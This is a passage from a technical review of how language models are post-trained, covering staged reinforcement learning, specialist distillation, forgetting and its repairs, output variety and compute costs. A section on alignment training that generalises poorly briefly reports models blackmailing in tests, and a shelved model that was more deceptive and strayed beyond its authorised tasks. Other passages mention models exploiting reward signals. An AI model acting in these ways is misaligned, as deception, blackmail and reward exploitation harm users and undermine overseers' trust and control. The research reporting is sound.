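The three assistants score within about 4 points of each other in science and mathematics, but the best and worst are about 30 to 60 points apart in instruction following and customer service. Since all three started from the same weights, post-training must account for these differences, which is strong evidence that the choice of post-training matters. However, the base model may already have had some of the ability, and better training may only have made it more reliable.

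### What each stage added

Rufus-Air went through fine-tuning and then seven stages of reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues generally put the stages with rewards that are hard to cheat first, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer. Training against people's general preferences came last, because a model can more easily learn to exploit that kind of reward. The table gives one test for each reinforcement learning stage, measured just before and just after it:

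| Stage | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Multi-challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General tool use | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Software and terminal work | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Web search | Seal-0 (research questions) | 48.6 | 54.0 |
| General preferences | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

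The largest gain, 24.7 points, came from the instruction-following stage. It used about 14,000 single requests with two to six constraints each, such as a limit on the length of every paragraph, and about 13,000 conversations averaging six turns. In the conversations, a language model played a user who tried to make the assistant fail by adding instructions, changing earlier ones and introducing distractions. A program or a judge model then checked the final response against a list of requirements, which might include not recommending shellfish to a user who mentioned an allergy in the first message.

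The model received a reward only if it met every requirement on the list. When Chang and colleagues also included optional qualities, it began to write long, repetitive responses aimed at covering everything. When the list contained only necessary requirements, the responses became shorter during training.

This stage took only 90 training steps and raised the IFBench score from 63.8 to 77.8 and the GPQA score by 3.2 points. The 2025 AIME score fell by 1.2 points, less than one problem's worth. These results show little sign of an alignment tax on reasoning. However, the training tasks were similar in form to the tests, so the gain on ordinary requests may be smaller.

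The stage-by-stage results are incomplete. Chang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the developer's finished assistant, not with the base model. It scored 24 points higher than that assistant on IFBench and 6 points lower on GPQA. The small gain on SWE-bench Verified had also disappeared by the end of training.

Creative writing scores improved in the last stage but remained below those of the developer's version. The cause is unclear because Chang and colleagues give no earlier creative writing scores. The result is consistent with West and Potts' finding that fine-tuning can make writing less original.

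### Training specialists and combining them

Training a model for one skill after another can damage what it learned earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoids some of this by training separate specialists and then teaching their skills to a single model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the procedure, which the company used for models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters:

1. Developers pretrain a base model, on 33 trillion tokens for the largest version.
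2. For each field, they fine-tune a separate copy on examples from that field. The fields include mathematics, coding, work as an agent, and instruction following.
3. They train each copy further with reinforcement learning, using rewards suited to its field.
4. They train one final model to reproduce what more than ten specialists do, using on-policy distillation.

The reinforcement learning algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm then calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage each answer:

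advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are wrong, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

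A program can check a mathematical result, but not whether an essay is good. For such tasks, DeepSeek now has the model being trained judge the answers against written criteria, instead of training a separate reward model to produce a single score, which is what OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging as well as its writing. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small set of human judgements.

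The last step works like Ye and colleagues' context distillation, except that the specialists take the place of the prompted teacher. The loss is

sum over specialists of w × KL(final model, specialist)

where w is the weight given to a specialist and KL is the same measure of the difference between two models' probabilities. DeepSeek calculates it over the whole vocabulary, because an estimate from only the chosen token made training less stable. On-policy distillation replaced a stage in which the previous model had learned several fields at once through reinforcement learning.

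Prompts still have a role in the finished model. DeepSeek trained it to reason at three levels of effort, and the highest level also adds an instruction to the system prompt with the words "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted".

A DeepSeek model card includes scores for the largest model before and after post-training. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 73.5, while the finished model scored 82.9 without written reasoning and 87.5 at the highest reasoning effort. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, the base model scored 55.2, while the finished model scored 45.0 without written reasoning and 57.9 at the highest effort. The comparison is rough because the base model had worked examples in its prompts, 5 for MMLU-Pro and 25 for SimpleQA-Verified. The scores suggest that post-training improved reasoning much more than knowledge, and may have made facts harder to recall without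 written reasoning.

### The same approach at other developers

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a similar procedure. Upstage first fine-tuned a 250-billion-parameter model and trained it with reinforcement learning in several fields. The company then trained twelve specialist models and combined them by on-policy distillation. Four of the specialists dealt with behaviour: following instructions, matching human preferences, safety, and declining to answer when appropriate.

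Each prompt went to one specialist, and the final model learned only to match that specialist's probabilities. The final model needed to write just one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group of answers to compare. The developers accepted that a model trained this way would probably not surpass the specialists.

The developers of K2-Horizon changed both the order and the way of combining specialists. They started reinforcement learning directly from the midtrained 375-billion-parameter model and made five specialists, including one for instruction following. They combined the specialists' weights mathematically, which took a few minutes, and only then fine-tuned the result on example answers to correct remaining weaknesses. These are some of the scores before that final fine-tuning:

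| Test | After midtraining | Specialist | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Omniscience, correct answers | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
| Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |

Post-training hardly changed how many facts the model recalled, but it made the model much better at avoiding false answers. The reward for the instruction-following specialist encouraged this. On questions with a known answer, it gave 1 for a correct response, 0.25 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong response. Guessing therefore had a higher expected reward than declining only if the guess had more than a 25% chance of being right.

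The IFBench scores also support teaching models to follow instructions earlier. The midtraining data included instruction-following examples and agents' work in the chat format, and the midtrained model scored 53.0 before any post-training. The finished GLM-4.5-Air assistant scored 33.6 in Chang and colleagues' tests, but it is less than a third of the midtrained model's size.

The smaller K2-Horizon models show that developers can leave out individual post-training stages. Two medium-sized models had fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, had reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation but no fine-tuning. All six models still went through some form of post-training.

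### New skills or more reliable ones

A model may solve more problems after reinforcement learning because it has learned something new, or because it now succeeds regularly at problems it used to solve only occasionally. Giving the model many attempts at each problem helps distinguish the two.

The K2-Horizon developers did this for their specialist in office work, using tasks from its training. The share of tasks solved in a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. *K2-Horizon* concludes that most of the improvement came from making existing abilities more reliable, but that the model also solved some tasks that had been out of its reach.

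Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 7.3 points with one attempt but by only 2.3 points with eight.

These results partly support both sides. Before this stage, the models could already do much of what they did after it, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest. But an agent that takes dozens of steps needs to get nearly all of them right, so much of the skill's usefulness depends on reliability. In both experiments, the starting model had already been through midtraining or fine-tuning on similar work, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary base models.

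### Reinforcement learning without example answers

Reinforcement learning can also start directly from a base model, without fine-tuning on example answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known attempt, a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek left out example answers because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

The base model received a short prompt describing a conversation in which an assistant reasons first and then answers, with tags around each part. It wrote 16 responses to each question. A program rewarded correct results in mathematics, programming and logic, and also rewarded use of the tags. DeepSeek did not use a trained reward model for these tasks because, in its experience, models learn to exploit one during long training.

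After 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The responses also became much longer as the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this behaviour during reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero was still a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore made a second model, R1, in four stages:

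1. Developers fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. They used reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly lowered performance.
3. They fine-tuned again, on about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of other tasks, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). The reasoning examples were correct answers written by the model from the second stage.
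4. They used reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful, as well as better at reasoning.

The last stage used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. Training longer with these rewards could lead the model to exploit them.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can become good at mathematics without learning from example answers in post-training. Its faults were in tasks and qualities that the reward did not cover. Fine-tuning was a practical way to teach them, since an example can demonstrate readable prose even when no program can measure readability.

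*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* continues this approach in its experiments on exact constraints, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) extends it to a trillion parameters. The large K2-Horizon model also went into reinforcement learning without a separate fine-tuning stage, although its midtraining had included similar data.

DeepSeek, however, fine-tuned every V4 specialist before reinforcement learning. This helps partly because the GRPO formula gives a model nothing to learn from when all its answers fail. Chang and colleagues report that fine-tuning gave their model enough early successes for reinforcement learning to build on and a consistent format that programs could check.

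### Fitting models to known tests

Hassid and colleagues accept that post-training now produces much of a model's performance, but they see this as a weakness. In their view, when models do badly on a new benchmark, developers collect training data that resembles it. Scores rise quickly, but the model has mainly learned a known kind of task.

Researchers argued that if post-training only brings out what a model learned earlier, models with no pretraining should fail. To test this, they started some models with the Qwen-2.5 design from random weights and fine-tuned them on about 100 billion tokens of either mathematical or programming solutions with written reasoning.

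They compared them with models that had the full 18 trillion tokens of pretraining, and with others that had only 10 billion tokens of general text. All went through the same fine-tuning. These are the percentages of problems solved in a single attempt, with mathematics averaged over four competitions:

| Parameters | Mathematics: no pretraining | Mathematics: 10 billion tokens | Mathematics: full pretraining | Coding: no pretraining | Coding: 10 billion tokens | Coding: full pretraining |
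|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 49.2 |
| 3 billion | 24.9 | 30.1 | 45.9 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 55.6 |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| 14 billion | 29.0 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

The models without pretraining did surprisingly well. The largest solved 51% of the coding problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 43% of the 2024 AIME problems. The makers of the training data had removed problems that closely resembled test problems, so copying is unlikely to explain the scores. Hassid and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly fits models to the kinds of tasks developers evaluate them on.

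The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a difficult skill, which contradicts a strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. But fine-tuning may work differently in a pretrained model. Training on the same solutions could teach mathematics to a model that knows none and help another model use what it already knows.

The gap between the models also shows how much pretraining contributes. At 7 billion parameters, the pretrained model solved about 77% more competition problems than the one without pretraining. At 14 billion, a small amount of general text closed 84% of the gap in mathematics but only about 31% in coding. Hassid and colleagues think this early text mostly gave the model a basic grasp of language and a better starting point, which would explain why so little of it helped so much in mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, however, adding the text made the results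 worse.

Mathematics and coding competitions also require relatively little knowledge of the world, which favours models without pretraining. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge this and write that pretraining "remains critical". They did not test reinforcement learning, which they say needs a model that can already produce some correct solutions.

The evidence about transfer is more worrying for defenders of post-training. Even with full pretraining, models fine-tuned only on mathematics did badly at coding, and vice versa. Commercial developers train on many fields together, which may help. For example, the combined K2-Horizon model improved from 37.8 to 46.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, although none of its specialists had trained for that test. However, the test requires skills that overlap with those of the specialists, so the result does not show that the model would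 do well at something entirely new.

### Alignment training that does not generalise

Poor transfer is a greater problem for values than for mathematics, because developers cannot anticipate every situation in which a model might cause harm. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, safety training on chats had not prevented the blackmail in Kutasov and colleagues' tests.

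In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026).

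The decision shows that even a leading developer cannot rely on its training to produce acceptable behaviour and has to test the finished model. A failed test does not show which part of training caused the problem, so the decision is not evidence that prompting or different pretraining would have worked better.

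## Whether the losses can be removed without giving up fine-tuning

Defenders of post-training mostly accept that it can weaken other abilities, but they think developers can prevent or repair the damage. If easy repairs work, the losses are faults of particular training recipes. The alternatives to fine-tuning become more attractive if no repair works, because the losses would then be inherent to fine-tuning.

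Researchers have tested most of the repairs on models that were already assistants and then learned something new, such as chemistry or stricter safety rules. Those results are good evidence about forgetting, but only indirect evidence about turning a base model into an assistant.

### Mixing old data back in

OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, but this recovered only part of the losses. The model still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and French-to-English translation.

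Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, examined when this kind of repair works. They add a second term to the fine-tuning loss, which penalises the model for changing its predictions on old text:

loss = loss on new data + w × KL(original model, new model) on old text

Here w sets how much the old text counts. Developers don't need the original pretraining data for this, because a model given only the token that marks the start of a text writes something resembling its pretraining data, even after instruction fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues used such text while teaching a 1-billion-parameter Llama assistant to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The penalty almost eliminated the model's losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary next-token training on another developer's pretraining text made the forgetting worse,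 perhaps because that text was new to the model.

The repair fails when a model has no spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve its Spanish without losing some of its English, while a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on about 40 tokens per parameter and Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 12,000, so some losses may be unavoidable in small, heavily trained models but not in large ones.

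*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar success with assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the hardest case, learning a series of new tasks lowered scores on the earlier ones by 13.9 points on average. Replaying the model's own outputs reduced the drop to 0.7 points with a replay budget of 10%, and to 2.3 points with 1%.

### Averaging the weights

Another repair needs no further training. It averages the base model and the tuned model, weight by weight:

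θ = (1 − λ) × θ_base + λ × θ_tuned

Here θ stands for all the weights, so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the tuned one. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried this with Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 27 billion parameters. These are some results for the largest, Gemma-3-27B:

| λ | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Hard mathematics problems |
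|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 49.4 | 0.037 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| 0.5 | 51.6 | 0.222 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| 0.8 | 50.5 | 0.314 | 77.6 | 62.1 |
| 0.9 | 49.7 | 0.342 | 78.4 | 61.9 |
| 1 (tuned) | 47.8 | 0.478 | 80.6 | 63.1 |

An even mixture was the most accurate on MMLU-Pro, nearly 4 points above the tuned model and 2 above the base model. It also undid more than half of the rise in calibration error. For the larger models, the best λ on knowledge tests was usually around 0.4 or 0.5.

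Improved calibration is the easier result to explain. Fine-tuning had raised the models' average confidence on a set of graduate-level science questions from about 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy, and moving the weights partway back reverses some of that increase in confidence.

Averaging the weights of the base and tuned models can raise accuracy because the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each of two questions has two possible answers, and averaging the weights roughly averages the models' logits. The base model favours the right answer by 2 logits on the first question and the wrong answer by 1 on the second. The tuned model favours the wrong answer by 1 on the first and the right answer by 5 on the second. The averaged model then favours the right answer by 0.5 on the first and by 2 on the second, so it gets both right, while the base and tuned models each get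 one wrong. Its confidence on the second question is 88%, compared with the tuned model's 99%.

Hu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, in which fine-tuning moves the weights into a narrow region that fits the instruction data very closely, and averaging moves them back towards a broader region, where models tend to generalise better. They have no formal theory of why an averaged model should outperform both of the models it combines.

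The accuracy gain may also depend on the test format. Measuring calibration this way requires the probabilities of the answer options, so the models presumably answered without written reasoning. Answering that way puts a tuned model at a disadvantage.

The even mixture is also a poor assistant, scoring 29 points below the tuned model on IFEval. At λ = 0.8, Gemma-3-27B lost only 3 points on IFEval and still undid more than a third of the rise in calibration error. This compromise did not work for other models. At λ = 0.9, IFEval scores fell from 71 to 57 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73 to 39 for Llama-3.1-8B.

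Safety training was just as fragile. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are safer, Gemma-3-12B fell from 86.4 to 58.2 at λ = 0.9. Hu and colleagues say that no mixture is less safe than its base model, but Qwen2.5-7B at λ = 0.9 did slightly worse than its base on both ToxiGen and a test of hazardous knowledge.

### Restricting the direction of updates

Averaging scales back everything fine-tuning changed, whether useful or harmful. Gradient projection tries to block only the harmful part, and does so during training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies it to safety training. The researchers first compute the gradient of the loss on a few hundred examples of general skills. This gives the directions in which a change to the weights would affect those skills most. They then remove from each safety update, g, whatever lies along these directions:

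new update = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors derived from examples of helpful and of truthful answers. With only one protected direction, (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). A small step in the new direction leaves the loss on the protected examples almost unchanged. This holds only near the current weights, so the researchers recompute the directions during training.

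They gave the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuning and then DPO on safety data, and compared the method with two other repairs. The mixed-in data consisted of general instructions, not pretraining text:

| Model | Refusing harmful requests | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA (factual recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
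| With weight averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 1.6 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.5 |
| With gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |

Averaging and mixing each lost more than two fifths of the improvement in safety. Projection kept all of it and almost all of the instruction following, although its MMLU score was the lowest of the five. Projection was less effective on Llama-3.1-8B, whose IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with ordinary training and to 57.7 with projection.

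Training with this method took just under 3 hours, compared with just over 4 for mixing in data and under 2 for ordinary fine-tuning. The method's main limitation is that developers have to choose which skills to protect. In a test with DPO alone, factual recall stayed at 1.9 when the researchers supplied only examples of helpfulness, and rose to 3.4 when they added examples of truthfulness. They did not test whether projection can protect calibration or variety.

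### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, while fine-tuning usually trains it on someone else's. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this is why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in words with probability 0.3, correctly with a formula with probability 0.1, and wrongly with probability 0.6. Training with a reward for correctness removes the wrong answer and can keep the two right answers in the same proportion, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the model is instead fine-tuned on examples that always use formulas, those probabilities have to move to 0 and 1. Both trained models are always right, but the KL distance from the original is 0.92 for the first and 2.30 for the second. The extra change teaches a style the task did not require.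 *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds the same effect in a simplified mathematical model, where fitting the style of correct examples disrupts predictions learned earlier.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, science and tool use with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, trying many settings for each. Scores on unrelated tests fell as the new skill improved with fine-tuning, but hardly changed with reinforcement learning. Distance from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment with images of digits. In the toy experiment, the researchers could also work out which correct labels would keep the model closest to the original. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage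 comes from the training data rather than the algorithm.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they taught assistants to follow instructions more exactly. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a larger model's answers raised its IFEval score by 25.2 points but lowered its average on other tests by 27.8 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised IFEval by 18.4 points and lowered the average on other tests by 3.4. Developers may not need full reinforcement learning to limit these losses. In tests with two Qwen models, fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting if the model wrote a fresh set of examples before each pass through the data.

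The explanation is less certain than the finding, because Chen and colleagues report that distance from the original model did not always predict forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's.

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models on a series of recent, unfamiliar tasks, and performance on the earlier tasks dropped sharply. The usual drift penalty did not help, because it measures drift on the new task while the damage occurs on the old ones. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found losses even on the prompts used for training. In mathematics, the share of problems a model could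 solve at least once in 32 attempts fell.

### How much depends on the settings

Much of fine-tuning's apparent disadvantage may come from badly chosen settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) revisited the worst case of forgetting that Chen and colleagues had reported, in which Llama-3.1-8B lost 38.5 points on other tasks after learning to answer MMLU questions. With different settings, ordinary fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on MMLU and caused essentially no loss on other tasks. In another experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9 points on other tasks, so a developer who looked only at the new task would choose the more damaging settings.

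Joshi and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the model that can see the example answer. They chose the settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change in other abilities. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points:

| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
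|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On a third task, using software tools, ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers, both gained 28.5 points and lost little. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore avoid most forgetting on some tasks, but self-distillation was clearly better on the law questions. It also worked across a wider range of settings. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

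Most of the losses appeared in tests that required the model to write something, such as code or a solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The models may have kept much of the knowledge but lost some of the ability to express it. This is the best evidence that forgetting results from how fine-tuning is done rather than from fine-tuning itself. It covers accuracy and safety but not calibration or variety.

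### Getting variety back

A prompt can recover some variety without changing the model. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks among them. A fine-tuned model asked for a joke about coffee tends to tell the most typical one, but if it is asked for five jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a list of different jokes. The method assumes that the model can still produce varied answers and that the usual request fails to bring them out. Fine-tuning may also have made the model overconfident, which would make its stated probabilities less reliable.

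Another method, BACo, chooses between the base model and its tuned version at every token. The tuned model supplies punctuation, formatting and any word that is easy to predict, and the base model supplies the rest. This is almost the reverse of Nudging, which steers the answer at the hard-to-predict words, where BACo lets it vary.

BACo needs two models at run time. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) used it to produce training data for a single model instead. They took 4,000 writing prompts, had BACo write three answers to each, and put markers around the passages that came from the base model. They then fine-tuned the assistant on these answers. The resulting model inserts the markers itself and writes more freely between them.

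When asked several times for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B assistant began three stories with "I woke up to an eerie silence". The retrained model's stories opened differently. A measure of plot diversity rose from 0.37 to 0.55. It also rose for the four other models, which had up to 32 billion parameters. BACo itself raised this measure for only two of the four models the researchers tested it on.

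Human judges considered the retrained Llama model more creative in 70.3% of comparisons. They also found it more varied in 57.4%, but that could be chance with only 50 prompts. The judges disagreed so much about quality that Sahu and colleagues relied on automatic scores, which were mixed. Coherence and relevance fell for all five models, with Llama's relevance dropping from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. A separate model trained to predict people's judgements of writing gave four of the five higher scores.

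More variety in a model's answers may also help later reinforcement learning, because the model learns nothing from a group of equally good answers. After the same training on mathematics problems, an ordinary Qwen3-8B assistant improved by 0.6 points on AMC, a set of competition problems, while the version with more varied answers improved by 5.0. Both improved by 3.5 points on problems like those in the training data.

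Since CreativeInstruct is itself a fine-tuning method, its results suggest that low variety depends largely on the training data. But the varied passages came from a base model, so the method still requires access to one.

### Losses that follow from the goal

Some changes that look like damage are what the developers wanted. A base model asked for a tiramisu recipe may write another request, a forum comment or a recipe, while an assistant should nearly always write a recipe. Training a model to do this makes its output less varied and makes it worse at predicting ordinary web text, but a repair should not undo these changes.

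A loss is accidental if the model could have avoided it and still done what the training was for. Weaker translation, invented facts and badly formatted JSON are clear examples. Answering 7 to most requests for a random number is another, because the user asked for randomness. Similarity between poems is harder to classify. Each user may want the single best poem, yet thousands of users asking for one will get nearly the same opening line. A sensible goal is an assistant that gives its best answer by default and varied answers on request. Verbalized sampling and CreativeInstruct both aim at something close to that.

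Calibration belongs partly to each group. If a model has evidence that makes one answer 60% likely to be right, and training rewards only correct answers, the best policy is to give that answer every time. The probability of its tokens then approaches 100% and the calibration error on such questions approaches 0.4, even though the model has lost no information. Token probabilities now measure how likely the model is to give an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be true. Part of the rise in calibration error that Huang and colleagues measured may therefore follow directly from the goal.

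An assistant can give its best answer without overstating the chance that it is right, so it should not say it is 95% sure when it is right 60% of the time. Fine-tuned models are also worse calibrated when researchers ask them how confident they are. That loss is accidental, and mixing weights is a crude way to repair it. Rewarding accurate statements of confidence would be a more direct remedy.

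### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would start from one base model and give each method the same computation. It would compare fine-tuning with carefully chosen settings, fine-tuning with earlier training data mixed in, gradient projection, and training on the model's own answers, and it would apply weight averaging to each result. It should also include the unmodified base model with a good prompt, which critics propose as the alternative to fine-tuning.

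The researchers would then run the same tests of accuracy, calibration and variety on all the models and compare them at equal levels of instruction following. Otherwise a repair could seem to work only because it made the model worse at following instructions, as an even mixture of weights does. The calibration tests should cover both stated confidence and token probabilities, and the variety tests should include some requests that call for variety and some that don't.

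Hu and colleagues came closest. They measured all three qualities and instruction following, but they tested only one kind of repair, and their largest model had 27 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's largest has 1.6 trillion. If a repaired model at DeepSeek's scale followed instructions as well as an ordinary assistant and kept the base model's calibration and its variety on request, the losses would be due to the way fine-tuning is currently done. They would be inherent in fine-tuning if every repair improved one quality only by making another worse.

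## What each method costs at scale and how much control it gives

A developer pays for fine-tuning once, before release. A prompt or a guidance model needs less preparation but adds a cost to every request, while putting instructions or values into pretraining brings the expense forward to when the model is first trained. The timing also affects control, because a developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes but has to train the model further to change what it learned in pretraining.

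### When a prompt costs as much as fine-tuning

A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, which *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) calls the standard estimate. Training takes about six, because working out how each weight affected the loss takes roughly twice as many operations as reading the token. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same three-to-one ratio between training and inference.

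For a model with N parameters, fine-tuning on T tokens therefore takes about 6NT operations, and a prompt of P tokens adds 2NP to each request. The two costs are equal after R requests if

2NPR = 6NT, so R = 3T / P

The size of the model cancels out. With a billion training tokens and a 1,000-token prompt, about the length of URIAL, the costs are equal after 3 million requests. The same prompt gives these results for some of the datasets in earlier sections:

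| Fine-tuning data | Training tokens | Requests until the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA, one pass through the data | 750,000 | 2,250 |
| Rufus-Air, responses only | 27 billion | 81 million |
| Largest K2-Horizon model | 330 billion | 990 million |

Even the last figure is small for a large service. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating around 100 billion tokens a day. If an average answer had 500 tokens, that would be 200 million requests a day. A service of that size would reach 3 million requests in about 20 minutes and 990 million in five days. A company with 1,000 requests a day would need more than eight years to reach 3 million, so it would save computation by using the prompt.

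The formula leaves out the cost of writing training data, paying staff and repeating failed runs, all of which make prompting cheaper by comparison. It also assumes that the two methods work equally well, which is not true of recent models. Fine-tuned assistants usually get a prompt too, so fine-tuning saves only the cost of the difference in prompt length.

### Prompt caching

The URIAL prompt is the same for every request, so Lin and colleagues point out that a model can process it once and reuse the stored result. This technique, called prompt caching, does not work for methods that look up different examples for each question.

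According to Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, reading a stored prompt costs a tenth of the normal input price. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes or twice the normal price for an hour. The five-minute option becomes cheaper than not caching at the second request (1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35, against 2), and the one-hour option at the third (2.2 against 3). Caching saves nothing for a service with only a few requests a day.

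Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, costs $3 per million input tokens. A 1,000-token prompt therefore costs $3,000 per million requests without caching and about $300 with it. If prices reflect the cost of computing, caching moves the break-even point from 3 million requests to about 30 million. Prices are only a rough guide, since they also cover profit and the memory used to store prompts.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

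The figure of six operations applies to training on existing text. Reinforcement learning also requires generating and assessing answers, which *SortedRL* (2026) counts as separate stages from the update. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, checking it against the starting model takes another 2N, and scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes 2N more. Adding 6N for the update brings the total to about 12N, twice the compute of fine-tuning.

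In practice the difference is larger. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, but it has to generate new tokens one at a time, loading its weights from memory for each one. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which generation took from 70% to more than 90% of the time in each training step. Ettinger and colleagues report that the processors updating Olmo 3's weights spent 75% of their time waiting for new answers. The team used about five times as much computing capacity for generation as for training, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

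*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the computing time for each stage of training a Cantonese model. Reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), or 2,472 including failed attempts. Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training took 327 GPU-hours altogether. In the larger model's training, answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and accounted for most of the waiting time.

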